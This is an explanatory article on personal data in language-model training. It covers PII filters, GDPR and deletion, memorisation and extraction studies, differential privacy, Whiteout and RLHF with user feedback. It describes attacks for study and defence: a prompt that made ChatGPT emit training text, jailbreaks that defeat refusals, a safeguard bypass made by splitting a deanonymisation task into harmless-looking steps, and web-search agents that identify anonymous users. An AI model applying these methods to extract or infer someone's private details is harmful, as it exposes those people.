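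Larger models find more personal data. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared them with Presidio, a widely used tool, originally from Microsoft, that combines pattern matching with name recognition. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Running models of that size over trillions of words would cost far more than running a small detector, and they would still miss about a quarter of the most sensitive items.

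### Cases that a detector cannot settle

A model must see names in training to be able to say who wrote *Middlemarch*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures and to understand how names and addresses work in language. Privacy Filter therefore tries to mask information only about private people. OpenAI has also trained an internal version that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

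The same name may need to be kept on one page and removed from another. A councillor's name belongs in a record of how the council voted, but may need to be removed from posts the councillor made in an online group for people with depression. A private person may also share a name with a film star. The detector has to distinguish these cases using the surrounding text, and OpenAI warns that the detector can mask public names when that text is ambiguous.

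In the invented business email that OpenAI's launch post uses as an example, Privacy Filter seems to make a mistake. It masks a product's launch date as a "private date", a label that OpenAI reserves for dates that identify a private person. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that, on the small test that comes with the software, dates were the largest source of false alarms (44.5%) and non-English addresses were the most common misses.

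Detectors also work less well in languages with little training data. Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 96.9% of card, tax and social security numbers with undisputed labels in each of six European languages, but about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. When Uppala tested Privacy Filter on names alone, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

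OpenAI's tests, on invented text, gave 89.0% recall in Russian and 85.6% in Arabic. The names in Uppala's test came from encyclopedic and news text, and many probably belong to public figures whom the filter is meant to leave alone, so the test probably understates how well the filter works. But that doesn't explain why the filter did much worse in Farsi and Ukrainian than in English.

Facts that are harmless separately can identify someone in combination. Krčo and colleagues cite research from 2000 which found that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. As a rough illustration, there are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date over 80 years, so if 10,000 people live in a postcode area, each shares a combination with only 0.17 others on average, and about 84% share it with nobody.

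Krčo and colleagues used this idea to test 12 anonymisation tools. They generated texts about invented but realistic Americans, ran the tools on them, and asked a language model to work out who each person was. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or address, or enough other facts to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. Averaged over the tools, the model identified the person in 44% of cases when the texts gave details in standard form and 69% when the forms were unusual. The researchers chose people who were easy to identify from their details, so these rates overstate the risk for ordinary web pages, but no tool removed the risk completely.

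### What developers disclose

In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI now says that it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", which is little different from its 2023 promise to do so "where feasible". On its privacy pages, OpenAI still sets no minimum recall and doesn't report how much it removes or misses. The published accuracy of Privacy Filter is only a rough guide to how well OpenAI filters its own data, because it uses a further-trained version.

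OpenAI tells users that its models do not store copies of their training data. Although the weights do not contain the documents as files, a model can still repeat some passages word for word, as Subramani and colleagues found with email addresses in an open model.

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The company says it masks mainly email addresses and numbers such as phone numbers in text that it collects itself. It does not filter public datasets again because, it says, their publishers have already dealt with personal data.

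One of those datasets is FineWeb-2. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model trained on it, FineWeb-2's publishers anonymise email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. A phone number that SK Telecom would mask in its own crawled pages can therefore still reach its model through FineWeb-2.

Open projects make such gaps easier to find. Apertus's developers have published the code that prepares their data, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) and *The German Commons* (2025) list the identifiers that their filters replace.

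| Dataset | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Bank account numbers | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-2 | Yes | Public ones | No | No | No |
| Apertus | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Common Pile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German Commons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four filters covers names, although the German project uses Presidio, which can recognise them. Apertus's developers also leave mathematics and code unfiltered, because patterns produce too many false alarms there. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) supports their reasoning. It found that only about a quarter of Presidio's detections in tutoring conversations were correct, because the tool flagged mathematical notation as identifiers. However, without filtering, a programmer's email address in a code file stays in the training set.

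### Conversations with users

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Before doing so, it separates them from user accounts and filters out identifying information. Separating a conversation from its account removes the user's registered name and email address, but a detector has to find any personal details typed into the chat, such as a name, employer or diagnosis.

People write less predictably in chats than in forms. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall was 67.4% on numbers spelled out as words, such as "two six eight", and 63.1% on identifiers with unusual internal spacing.

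The opt-out covers a user's own conversations. If someone pastes in a friend's message to ask how to answer it, the friend has no setting to change. Users can delete their conversations, but deleting one after a model has trained on it does not change the model. OpenAI gives no fixed period for keeping training data. It says it keeps the data only as long as "reasonably necessary" and periodically reviews whether it still needs the data.

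### European law and deletion requests

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis. Large AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", the vaguest of the options. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepted that this could be a valid basis for training, as reported in Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024).

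The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out its expectations in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that the board considers consent generally unworkable for large-scale scraping. A developer that relies on legitimate interests instead must show that it has such an interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. It must also publish detailed privacy notices and let people opt out before collection.

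According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer can strengthen its case by excluding some categories of personal data or by pseudonymising the text (removing direct identifiers such as names). Better detectors could make the necessity test harder to pass, because a developer that can easily remove phone numbers will struggle to argue that it needs them to teach a model English.

Removing names from a dataset does not exempt it from the GDPR. Krčo and colleagues explain that the law applies to pseudonymous data and exempts only anonymous data, from which nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person directly or indirectly. The newsletter would probably fail that test even after perfect masking, because the phrase "the only vet in Little Harrow" could still identify someone. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) notes that the guidelines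 also cover organisations that acquire ready-made datasets, so a developer subject to the GDPR would be taking a risk by relying only on the publisher's filtering.

People in some countries can object to OpenAI's use of their data. OpenAI asks them for details such as their name, the relevant web addresses and examples of what the model wrote, and may ask them to prove their identity. It weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and can refuse. OpenAI offers to remove personal data from the model's outputs, which is easier than removing it from the model itself.

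Deleting a record from a dataset takes seconds, but a trained model has no separate entry for that record to delete. Each step of training adjusts the weights slightly to fit the current text. In the simplest version, the new weights are *w* − *ηg*, where *w* is the old weights, *g* is the direction in which the error on that text rises fastest, and *η* is a small step size. Suppose a person's page was used at step 1,000 of a million. The developer cannot remove its influence just by adding *ηg* back at the end, because every later step started from weights that the page had already changed.

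The sure way to remove the page's influence from a model is to repeat the whole training run without the page. Researchers have developed faster "unlearning" methods to approximate the result, but according to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board concedes in its guidelines that developers cannot yet easily make a model unlearn something. A developer can leave the page out of its next model and, in the meantime, block answers that contain Marta Quill's number. The number may still be in the current model's weights, and the model could reveal it in response to a question that the block doesn't recognise.

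## How much personal data models still reveal

A model trained on trillions of words can reproduce only a small part of them, so it may never output a phone number that got past a filter. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage when it stores the passage well enough to reproduce it. Memorisation of personal data is hard to measure because a model can also guess someone's details correctly.

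### How researchers test for memorisation

According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers who have the training text usually take a 100-token passage, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A match that long is rarely luck, because a model with an even chance of getting each token right would complete all 50 about once in 10^15 tries. But some text, such as a standard legal notice, is so predictable that a model could have a 98% chance of getting each token right without having seen the passage. It would then produce all 50 tokens 36% of the time.

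An output that matches a text does not prove that the model memorized it, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues. In one example, ChatGPT exactly reproduced both a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data and newly written prose that was not. A fair test runs the same procedure on text that was not in the training data and checks whether it succeeds less often.

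Because personal details are short, lucky guesses and hints in the prompt affect test results even more. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to test whether a model has memorized such details. A tester looking for Marta Quill's phone number could give the model the newsletter's text up to the number and see whether it continues correctly. The tester could also give only her name and ask for the number, which is closer to what a stalker would do, or ask for phone numbers in general and see whether hers appears.

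### The first extraction studies

For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages and examined the 1,800 that looked most like copies. They confirmed that 604 were memorised from its training data. Of those, 46 named people outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, some of them for businesses. The proportion memorised, about a third, can't be generalised to all of GPT-2's output because the researchers examined only the most suspicious passages.

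In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generate a passage that appears 10 times in the training text about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. A model trained on a deduplicated web dataset copied about one-twentieth as much of its training text as a model trained on the original dataset.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, tested two other defences on GPT-2 models further trained on court cases, emails and health reviews. With differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each record, the models still leaked about 3% of the personal details. Scrubbing, which replaces detected identifiers before training, stopped the details from leaking, but an attacker could still often tell whether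 a particular record had been in the training set. That alone can be harmful if the records come from a clinic. Combining the two defences worked against both attacks but made the models worse at predicting text.

In the best-known result, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) described a simple prompt that made ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, output training text instead of chatbot replies. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and 16.9% of the responses they checked contained memorised personal data. The attack made ChatGPT output training text about 150 times as often as it normally did. Post-training had made the memorised text much harder to see but had not removed it from the weights.

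*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes this as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT. Blocking one kind of prompt is a narrow fix, but developers have also reduced memorisation itself. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google reports that successive generations of its ordinary Gemma models memorised less of their training text, and attributes this to changes in their architecture and training.

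### Memory or a good guess

Luo and colleagues suspected that the prompts in many earlier tests had contained much of the answer. For example, a prompt that includes the fax number 020 7946 0856 already contains the first 10 of the 11 digits of the phone number 020 7946 0857. An email address often contains its owner's name and employer, which the prompt may also include. For each test, the researchers measured the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the correct answer, as a fraction of the answer's length.

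They used three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They took people's names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training text in 32 languages. The table shows results for the largest model.

| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when given the preceding text | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Correct when asked about the person | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |
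| Average overlap with the preceding text, correct answers | 90% | 85% |
| Average overlap with the preceding text, wrong answers | 50% | 18% |

When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. They conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated memorisation of personal data.

A model can harm someone as much by correctly guessing their personal data as by reproducing it from the training text. The difference matters more to a developer deciding what to delete, because deleting an email address from the training text won't stop a model from working it out from the person's name and their company's usual format.

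*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, an open model, reproduced memorised email addresses without being given hints. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times without naming anyone. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different email addresses from its training text, all from the published emails of the energy company Enron. They checked each address against that text, because models can easily make up realistic addresses.

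The difference between the two studies probably comes from repetition. An employee's address can appear in hundreds of Enron emails, whereas many of the addresses that Luo and colleagues tested came from scattered web pages. Marta Quill's number, printed in one newsletter, is more like those scattered addresses.

Models reveal much more about well-known people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 open models on facts about 200 people and found that memorisation rose with a person's web presence and with model size. To discount guesses that would fit anybody, Staufer compared the probability each model assigned to the true fact with the probabilities it assigned to false alternatives, and repeated the comparison with a generic phrase such as "this person" in place of the name.

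*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapted the method to commercial models and compared 100 famous people with 100 invented ones. Models converged on one answer far more often for the famous people. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, while two small open models scored 0.16 and 0.19. The larger models were usually right about dates of birth and citizenship, but usually wrong about net worth and step-parents. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores may not apply to the models people use now.

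A model can give the same answer consistently without it being true. Several models, for example, repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person writes with. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including judges and politicians. It gave a precise birthday for all of them, a consistent email address for 58% and a consistent home address for 54%. These figures measure how readily the model answers. Some of the addresses may be invented, though even an invented address could lead an angry stranger to someone's home.

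The size of these risks also matters in law. According to Staufer, data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that a model's weights do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that its developer must assess whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. An extraction test is one way to make that assessment.

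### What removal achieves

Developers can remove only the personal data their tools detect. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, taken from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. Its creators had filtered it for offensive content and supplied a tool that blurs faces. The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset with the default settings, searched the images and captions with software, and checked the matches by hand.

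Researchers found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. They also found 168 résumés of people they could confirm online were real by matching at least three details, and from these they estimate that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 such résumés. Some of the résumés they found gave the writer's disability, criminal record or children's dates of birth. The blurring tool missed an estimated 100 million or more real faces.

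This audit covers training data, so it doesn't show how much a model would reveal. But people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times, and each developer who trains on CommonPool inherits the same gaps. Blurring faces also doesn't always hide who someone is. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (2025) found that a prominent family of models advertised as trained on blurred faces was still highly vulnerable to an attack that recovers people's names.

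Removing one person's data can expose another person's, even when the removal works as intended. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text containing Enron email addresses, each inserted exactly once. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of ordinary web text and recorded which addresses it produced. They then deleted the addresses it had produced from the training data, trained again from the same starting point, and repeated the prompts.

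The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. The researchers had to remove addresses and retrain four times before the same prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because training varies a little from run to run, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data as a control. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than the controls did.

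The original model could already predict the newly exposed addresses easily. They seem to have been almost extractable, and became extractable once the easier ones were deleted. A developer that deletes only the details of people who complain may therefore put people who never complained at greater risk. It would need to test again after each round of deletions.

Adding data had a larger effect. When Borkar and colleagues trained on all of the addresses instead of half, the number they could extract rose fivefold, from 57 to 283. People whose data had been in the training set from the start also became more exposed, in one case by a factor of about 7.5.

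Later training can also make a model reveal personal data it saw earlier. In some runs, an address that the model had not revealed soon after seeing it became extractable after training on other text. When researchers retrained the models in 177 such cases without text that shared a name with the address, only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. This means a model that has seen Marta Quill's address once might start to reveal it after training on text about other people called Marta. A developer that tests only for the newest data would miss such leaks.

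The models tested were small, and email addresses share names and domains in a way that passport numbers don't, so the effects may be weaker in other models or for other kinds of personal data. However, Borkar and colleagues saw similar late exposure in tests with other models and data.

These experiments show only that removal and deduplication make a model less likely to repeat identifiers from its training text when prompted. The evidence is strongest for text that appears many times. The studies counted leaked details, and none measured whether fewer people suffered fraud, harassment or identity theft.

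### Differential privacy

Filtering protects only the details that a detector finds. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, so it also protects records that nobody has recognised as personal.

Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training method, which involves some randomness. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

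Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Epsilon (*ε*) limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome, and larger values allow more influence. Delta (*δ*) is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions to this limit. When both are zero, the record makes no difference.

Suppose training without Marta Quill's page has a one-in-a-million chance of producing, by luck, a model that readily gives her phone number. With *ε* = 2, including the page can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, because *e*^*ε* is about 7.4. With *ε* = 10, the limit is about 2.2%.

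Developers usually achieve this by changing the training step. Ordinary training averages the corrections that all the examples in a batch suggest. The private version shortens any correction longer than a fixed limit *C*, so that no example can pull too hard, and then adds random noise. If *g*ᵢ is the correction from example *i* and *B* is the number of examples in the batch, the model moves according to

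(1/*B*) × [sum of the shortened *g*ᵢ + noise of size *σC*]

The noise hides the contribution of any single example. Because the total is divided by *B*, a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise, and the model can still learn patterns that many examples share. This is why private training needs very large batches and a lot of computation.

VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, is Google's main test of differentially private training at scale. Google trained it from the start with *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, using batches of about 518,000 examples. To test for memorisation, Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model completed none of them, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount.

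The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a detail in seven sequences, the factor of *e*² becomes *e*^14, or about 1.2 million. Multiplying the one-in-a-million chance above by this factor gives a limit above 100%. The real risk may still be tiny, as Google's test suggests, but the guarantee no longer limits it, so deduplication is useful even with private training.

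Differential privacy makes language models much less capable. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma and several ordinary models write encyclopedia articles, then used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The first three rows below come from Google's tests and the last two from that paper. GPT-2 dates from 2019.

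| Score, % | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The science articles make the comparison look worse. They were added to Wikipedia after 2020, so GPT-2 could not have learned from them, while VaultGemma probably did, yet the two models were about equally accurate. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size but used the same mixture of training data, scored 50.3% on the science articles, so different training data doesn't explain the gap between VaultGemma and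 the Gemma models.

Ramesh and colleagues found the likely reason by teaching GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Over 15 passes through the data, the version trained without differential privacy learned facts that appeared once per pass. With *ε* = 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With *ε* = 13 or less, it learned none of them. Differential privacy limits the influence of individual records regardless of their meaning, so it suppresses a rare public fact along with a private phone number. The models made false statements in place of the facts they hadn't learned, so protecting one person from exposure could lead to more false claims about another.

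A cheaper option is to use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, for example on a hospital's records. Google warns that this does not protect anything the model memorised in pre-training. Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new articles about AI, 37.7% of the ordinary version's claims were supported, compared with 33.8% at *ε* = 16 and 31.6% at *ε* = 8, the strictest setting. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at *ε* = 8 it seems to have learned nothing useful from the articles. Ha and colleagues think mainstream developers are unlikely to adopt private training soon.

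### Refusals, filters and overwriting

Removing personal data changes what a model learns, whereas training the model to refuse requests for private people's details leaves the text it has memorised in place, as the 2023 attack on ChatGPT showed. Ha and colleagues object to refusal training in general because a jailbreak can make the model reveal what it was trained to withhold.

Output filters, which check a reply before the user sees it, also leave the memorised text in the model. A filter that looks for one person's phone number would miss it if the model wrote the digits as words, and a filter that blocks anything shaped like a phone number would also block a public library's number.

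Unlike removing personal data from the training set, refusals and filters can stop a model from revealing details that it guessed, found on the web or read in a document the user supplied. However, a developer that relied only on refusals would have no protection if a jailbreak got past them.

Ha and colleagues propose a different remedy, called Whiteout, for people who discover that a model already gives out their details. The developer fine-tunes the model on about 10 examples that link the person to a false but plausible value, such as an invented birthday or an address that doesn't exist. This is meant to make the true value no more likely than any wrong one. They tested Whiteout on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and report that it stopped the models from giving the true details. Jailbreaks and further training, which often defeat existing unlearning methods, did not bring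 the details back.

Whiteout teaches the model something false. A user who asks for a judge's birthday would get a wrong date with no warning, whereas a refusal would not mislead them. Someone could use the same technique to plant damaging falsehoods, so developers would have to verify every request, which would require somebody to collect the detail that the person wants to hide. Ha and colleagues leave verification to future work and assume that the detail has already disappeared from the public web.

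### Inferring traits and searching the web

Some privacy harms don't depend on the model having seen the person's data in training. Someone who writes online about lambing, a delayed school bus and the only vet in Little Harrow has revealed roughly where they live and something about their family. Given those posts in a prompt, a model can use general patterns in how people live and write to draw the same conclusions as an attentive reader. Removing such posts from the training data would not prevent this, because the evidence is in the prompt. Staufer cites a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues in which large models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

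Models can sometimes guess personal details from a name alone. Staufer and Morehouse let 303 residents of the European Union check what GPT-4o associated with their names, and 45% of its top guesses were right. Among the features people chose most often, accuracy was 94.4% for gender, 82.9% for sexual orientation and 74.3% for eye colour. It was lowest for height, weight and date of birth. Guesses were right 50.3% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for people who thought it didn't.

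That pattern suggests that GPT-4o was mostly inferring, since a model can often guess a gender from a first name but not a birthday. Guessing the most common answer would also often be right for sexual orientation. The test also helped the model, because participants entered the true answer and some prompts included its first two letters, while others used random letters. A model given "bl" as the start of an eye colour can guess "blue" without knowing much about the person. The 45% therefore overstates what a stranger could learn from a name alone, and is weak evidence of memorisation.

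Web search makes a more serious attack possible. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind online accounts. The accounts belonged to 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked them to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the user.

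The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. In most of the remaining cases it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator could need hours. The people in the test had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they weren't trying to hide, and the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less, because the agent can decline to answer when it is unsure.

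Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent identified nine correctly, as far as the researchers could tell, and two wrongly. An earlier researcher had got past the models' safeguards on the same transcripts by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps, which Lermen and colleagues did not need to do.

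In these attacks the agent can read the identifying facts on live web pages, so it doesn't need to have memorised them. Even if a developer deleted all of those pages from the training set, the agent could still find them online. To protect the scientists, Anthropic would have had to remove more from the transcripts before publishing them, including the descriptions of research that made the interviews worth reading.

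## How feedback from users is turned into changes in the model

Testing and data removal begin before a model is released. After that, the developer can also learn from users, who may rate a response, complain about it, correct it, or give up and leave. The developer has to decide what each of these reactions shows about the model.

### What a developer can learn after release

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it leaves out |
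|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs up | The few users who choose to rate | The reason for the rating, and everyone else's opinion |
| Written reports | Users who take the trouble to complain | Harm that users don't notice or don't mind |
| Flagged factual errors | Users who recognise an error | Errors that convince the reader |
| Corrections within a conversation | Users who keep trying | Users who give up, or act on a bad answer |
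| Comparisons between versions | Users whom the developer randomly assigns to each version | Effects that the developer doesn't measure, especially slow ones |
| Automated monitoring | The developer's own software | Problems it can't recognise, and what happens after the chat |

Users correct models much more often than they rate them. On Meta's chatbot, users give about 0.1% of the model's messages a "Love" reaction (a heart), according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again and indicated what they wanted changed, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

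Developers also pay people for feedback. OpenAI lists AI trainers, red teamers and employees as sources of feedback for RLHF, along with users whose settings allow it. Paid raters follow written instructions and can compare several responses to the same prompt. Standard RLHF depends on such comparisons.

### RLHF step by step

In RLHF, a developer uses people's judgements to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe:

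1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that customers had written. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

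No person judges the responses in the third step, so the developer can score far more of them than people could read. The developer can also repeat the second and third steps, collecting new rankings of the improved model's responses.

The reward model gives each response a number, *r*. The difference between two numbers predicts which response a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

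If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is sigmoid(1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to give a higher probability to the choices raters made. A ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairs to learn from.

A large gap between two responses' scores means that raters' choices are easy to predict, but the higher-scoring response may not be much better for the user. If almost every rater prefers a friendlier tone but few notice a wrong dose, the tone can affect the score more than the dose does.

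In the third step, the developer could simply train the model to get the highest possible reward. But the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses and can give unusual ones scores they don't deserve. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, meaning the one produced by the first step. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, training aims to maximise the average of

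*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × log(*π*_new(*y* | *x*) / *π*_original(*y* | *x*))

Here *π* is the probability that a model gives that response, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose a model can give only two answers to a question. It gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the cheerful one 3. The table shows how often the model would give the cheerful answer after ideal training.

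| Strength of penalty (*β*) | Share of cheerful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 23% |

With *β* = 1, a model that always gave the cheerful answer would get a reward of 3 but incur a penalty of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 1/0.1). Its total of 0.7 would be lower than the 1.2 it would get by not changing. The penalty limits how far a reward can move the model, whether that reward is mistaken or correct.

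RLHF alone had made the model worse at some tasks, such as translation, so OpenAI added a term to the objective to reward the model for predicting ordinary pre-training text.

### What InstructGPT gained

In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's. This fell to 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

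The people who judged InstructGPT had much in common with the contractors who provided its training data. Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had provided no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same suppliers as the training contractors. The training contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For most comparisons, OpenAI paid only one contractor to give a judgement.

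The model also became more truthful. In tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarisation, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The model had learned to do what people asked, even when the request was harmful.

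InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on two public tests of bias. These tests measure how strongly a model favours one of two sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a worker. When OpenAI instructed InstructGPT to be respectful, its preferences became stronger, which counts as more bias.

OpenAI first instructed paid contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. It then asked them to mark features they could see in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

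### What changes when users are the judges

Users usually rate one response at a time. These ratings are harder to interpret than a rater's comparison of two responses to the same prompt, which gives fairly direct evidence about the difference between them. If one user likes a poem and another dislikes some tax advice, their ratings could differ because of the responses, the topics or the users' moods.

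Han and colleagues measured part of this loss on a public set of paired judgements. They kept one response from each pair, labelled it as good or bad, and trained a reward model on those labels. This model was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. The result is encouraging for developers, but the labels still came from people who had seen both responses, which allows more careful judgement than seeing only one.

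Users also give feedback without instructions. OpenAI could tell contractors to rate false statements lower, but a user can send a Love reaction because an answer was correct, because it was kind, or because the conversation was over. Meta found that these reactions were especially common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to say goodbye.

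With so few ratings, a small group of users can have a large influence. If everyone received the same number of messages, but 5% of users sent hearts at ten times the rate of the rest, that 5% would supply about a third of the hearts. A reward model trained on those hearts would strongly reflect that group's preferences.

Users react to what they can judge at the time. Someone may thank a chatbot for investment advice and lose money a year later, when it is too late to change the rating. To measure a slightly later outcome, Han and colleagues checked which new users were still active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These are correlations,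 and users may keep using a product without benefiting from it.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta chose Love reactions as its training signal because they are linked to users staying and are easy to interpret as positive. Han and colleagues took a million examples from real use, 10% of which had received a Love reaction, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get one. They then combined its scores with those of two other reward models, trained on paid raters' judgements of helpfulness and safety.

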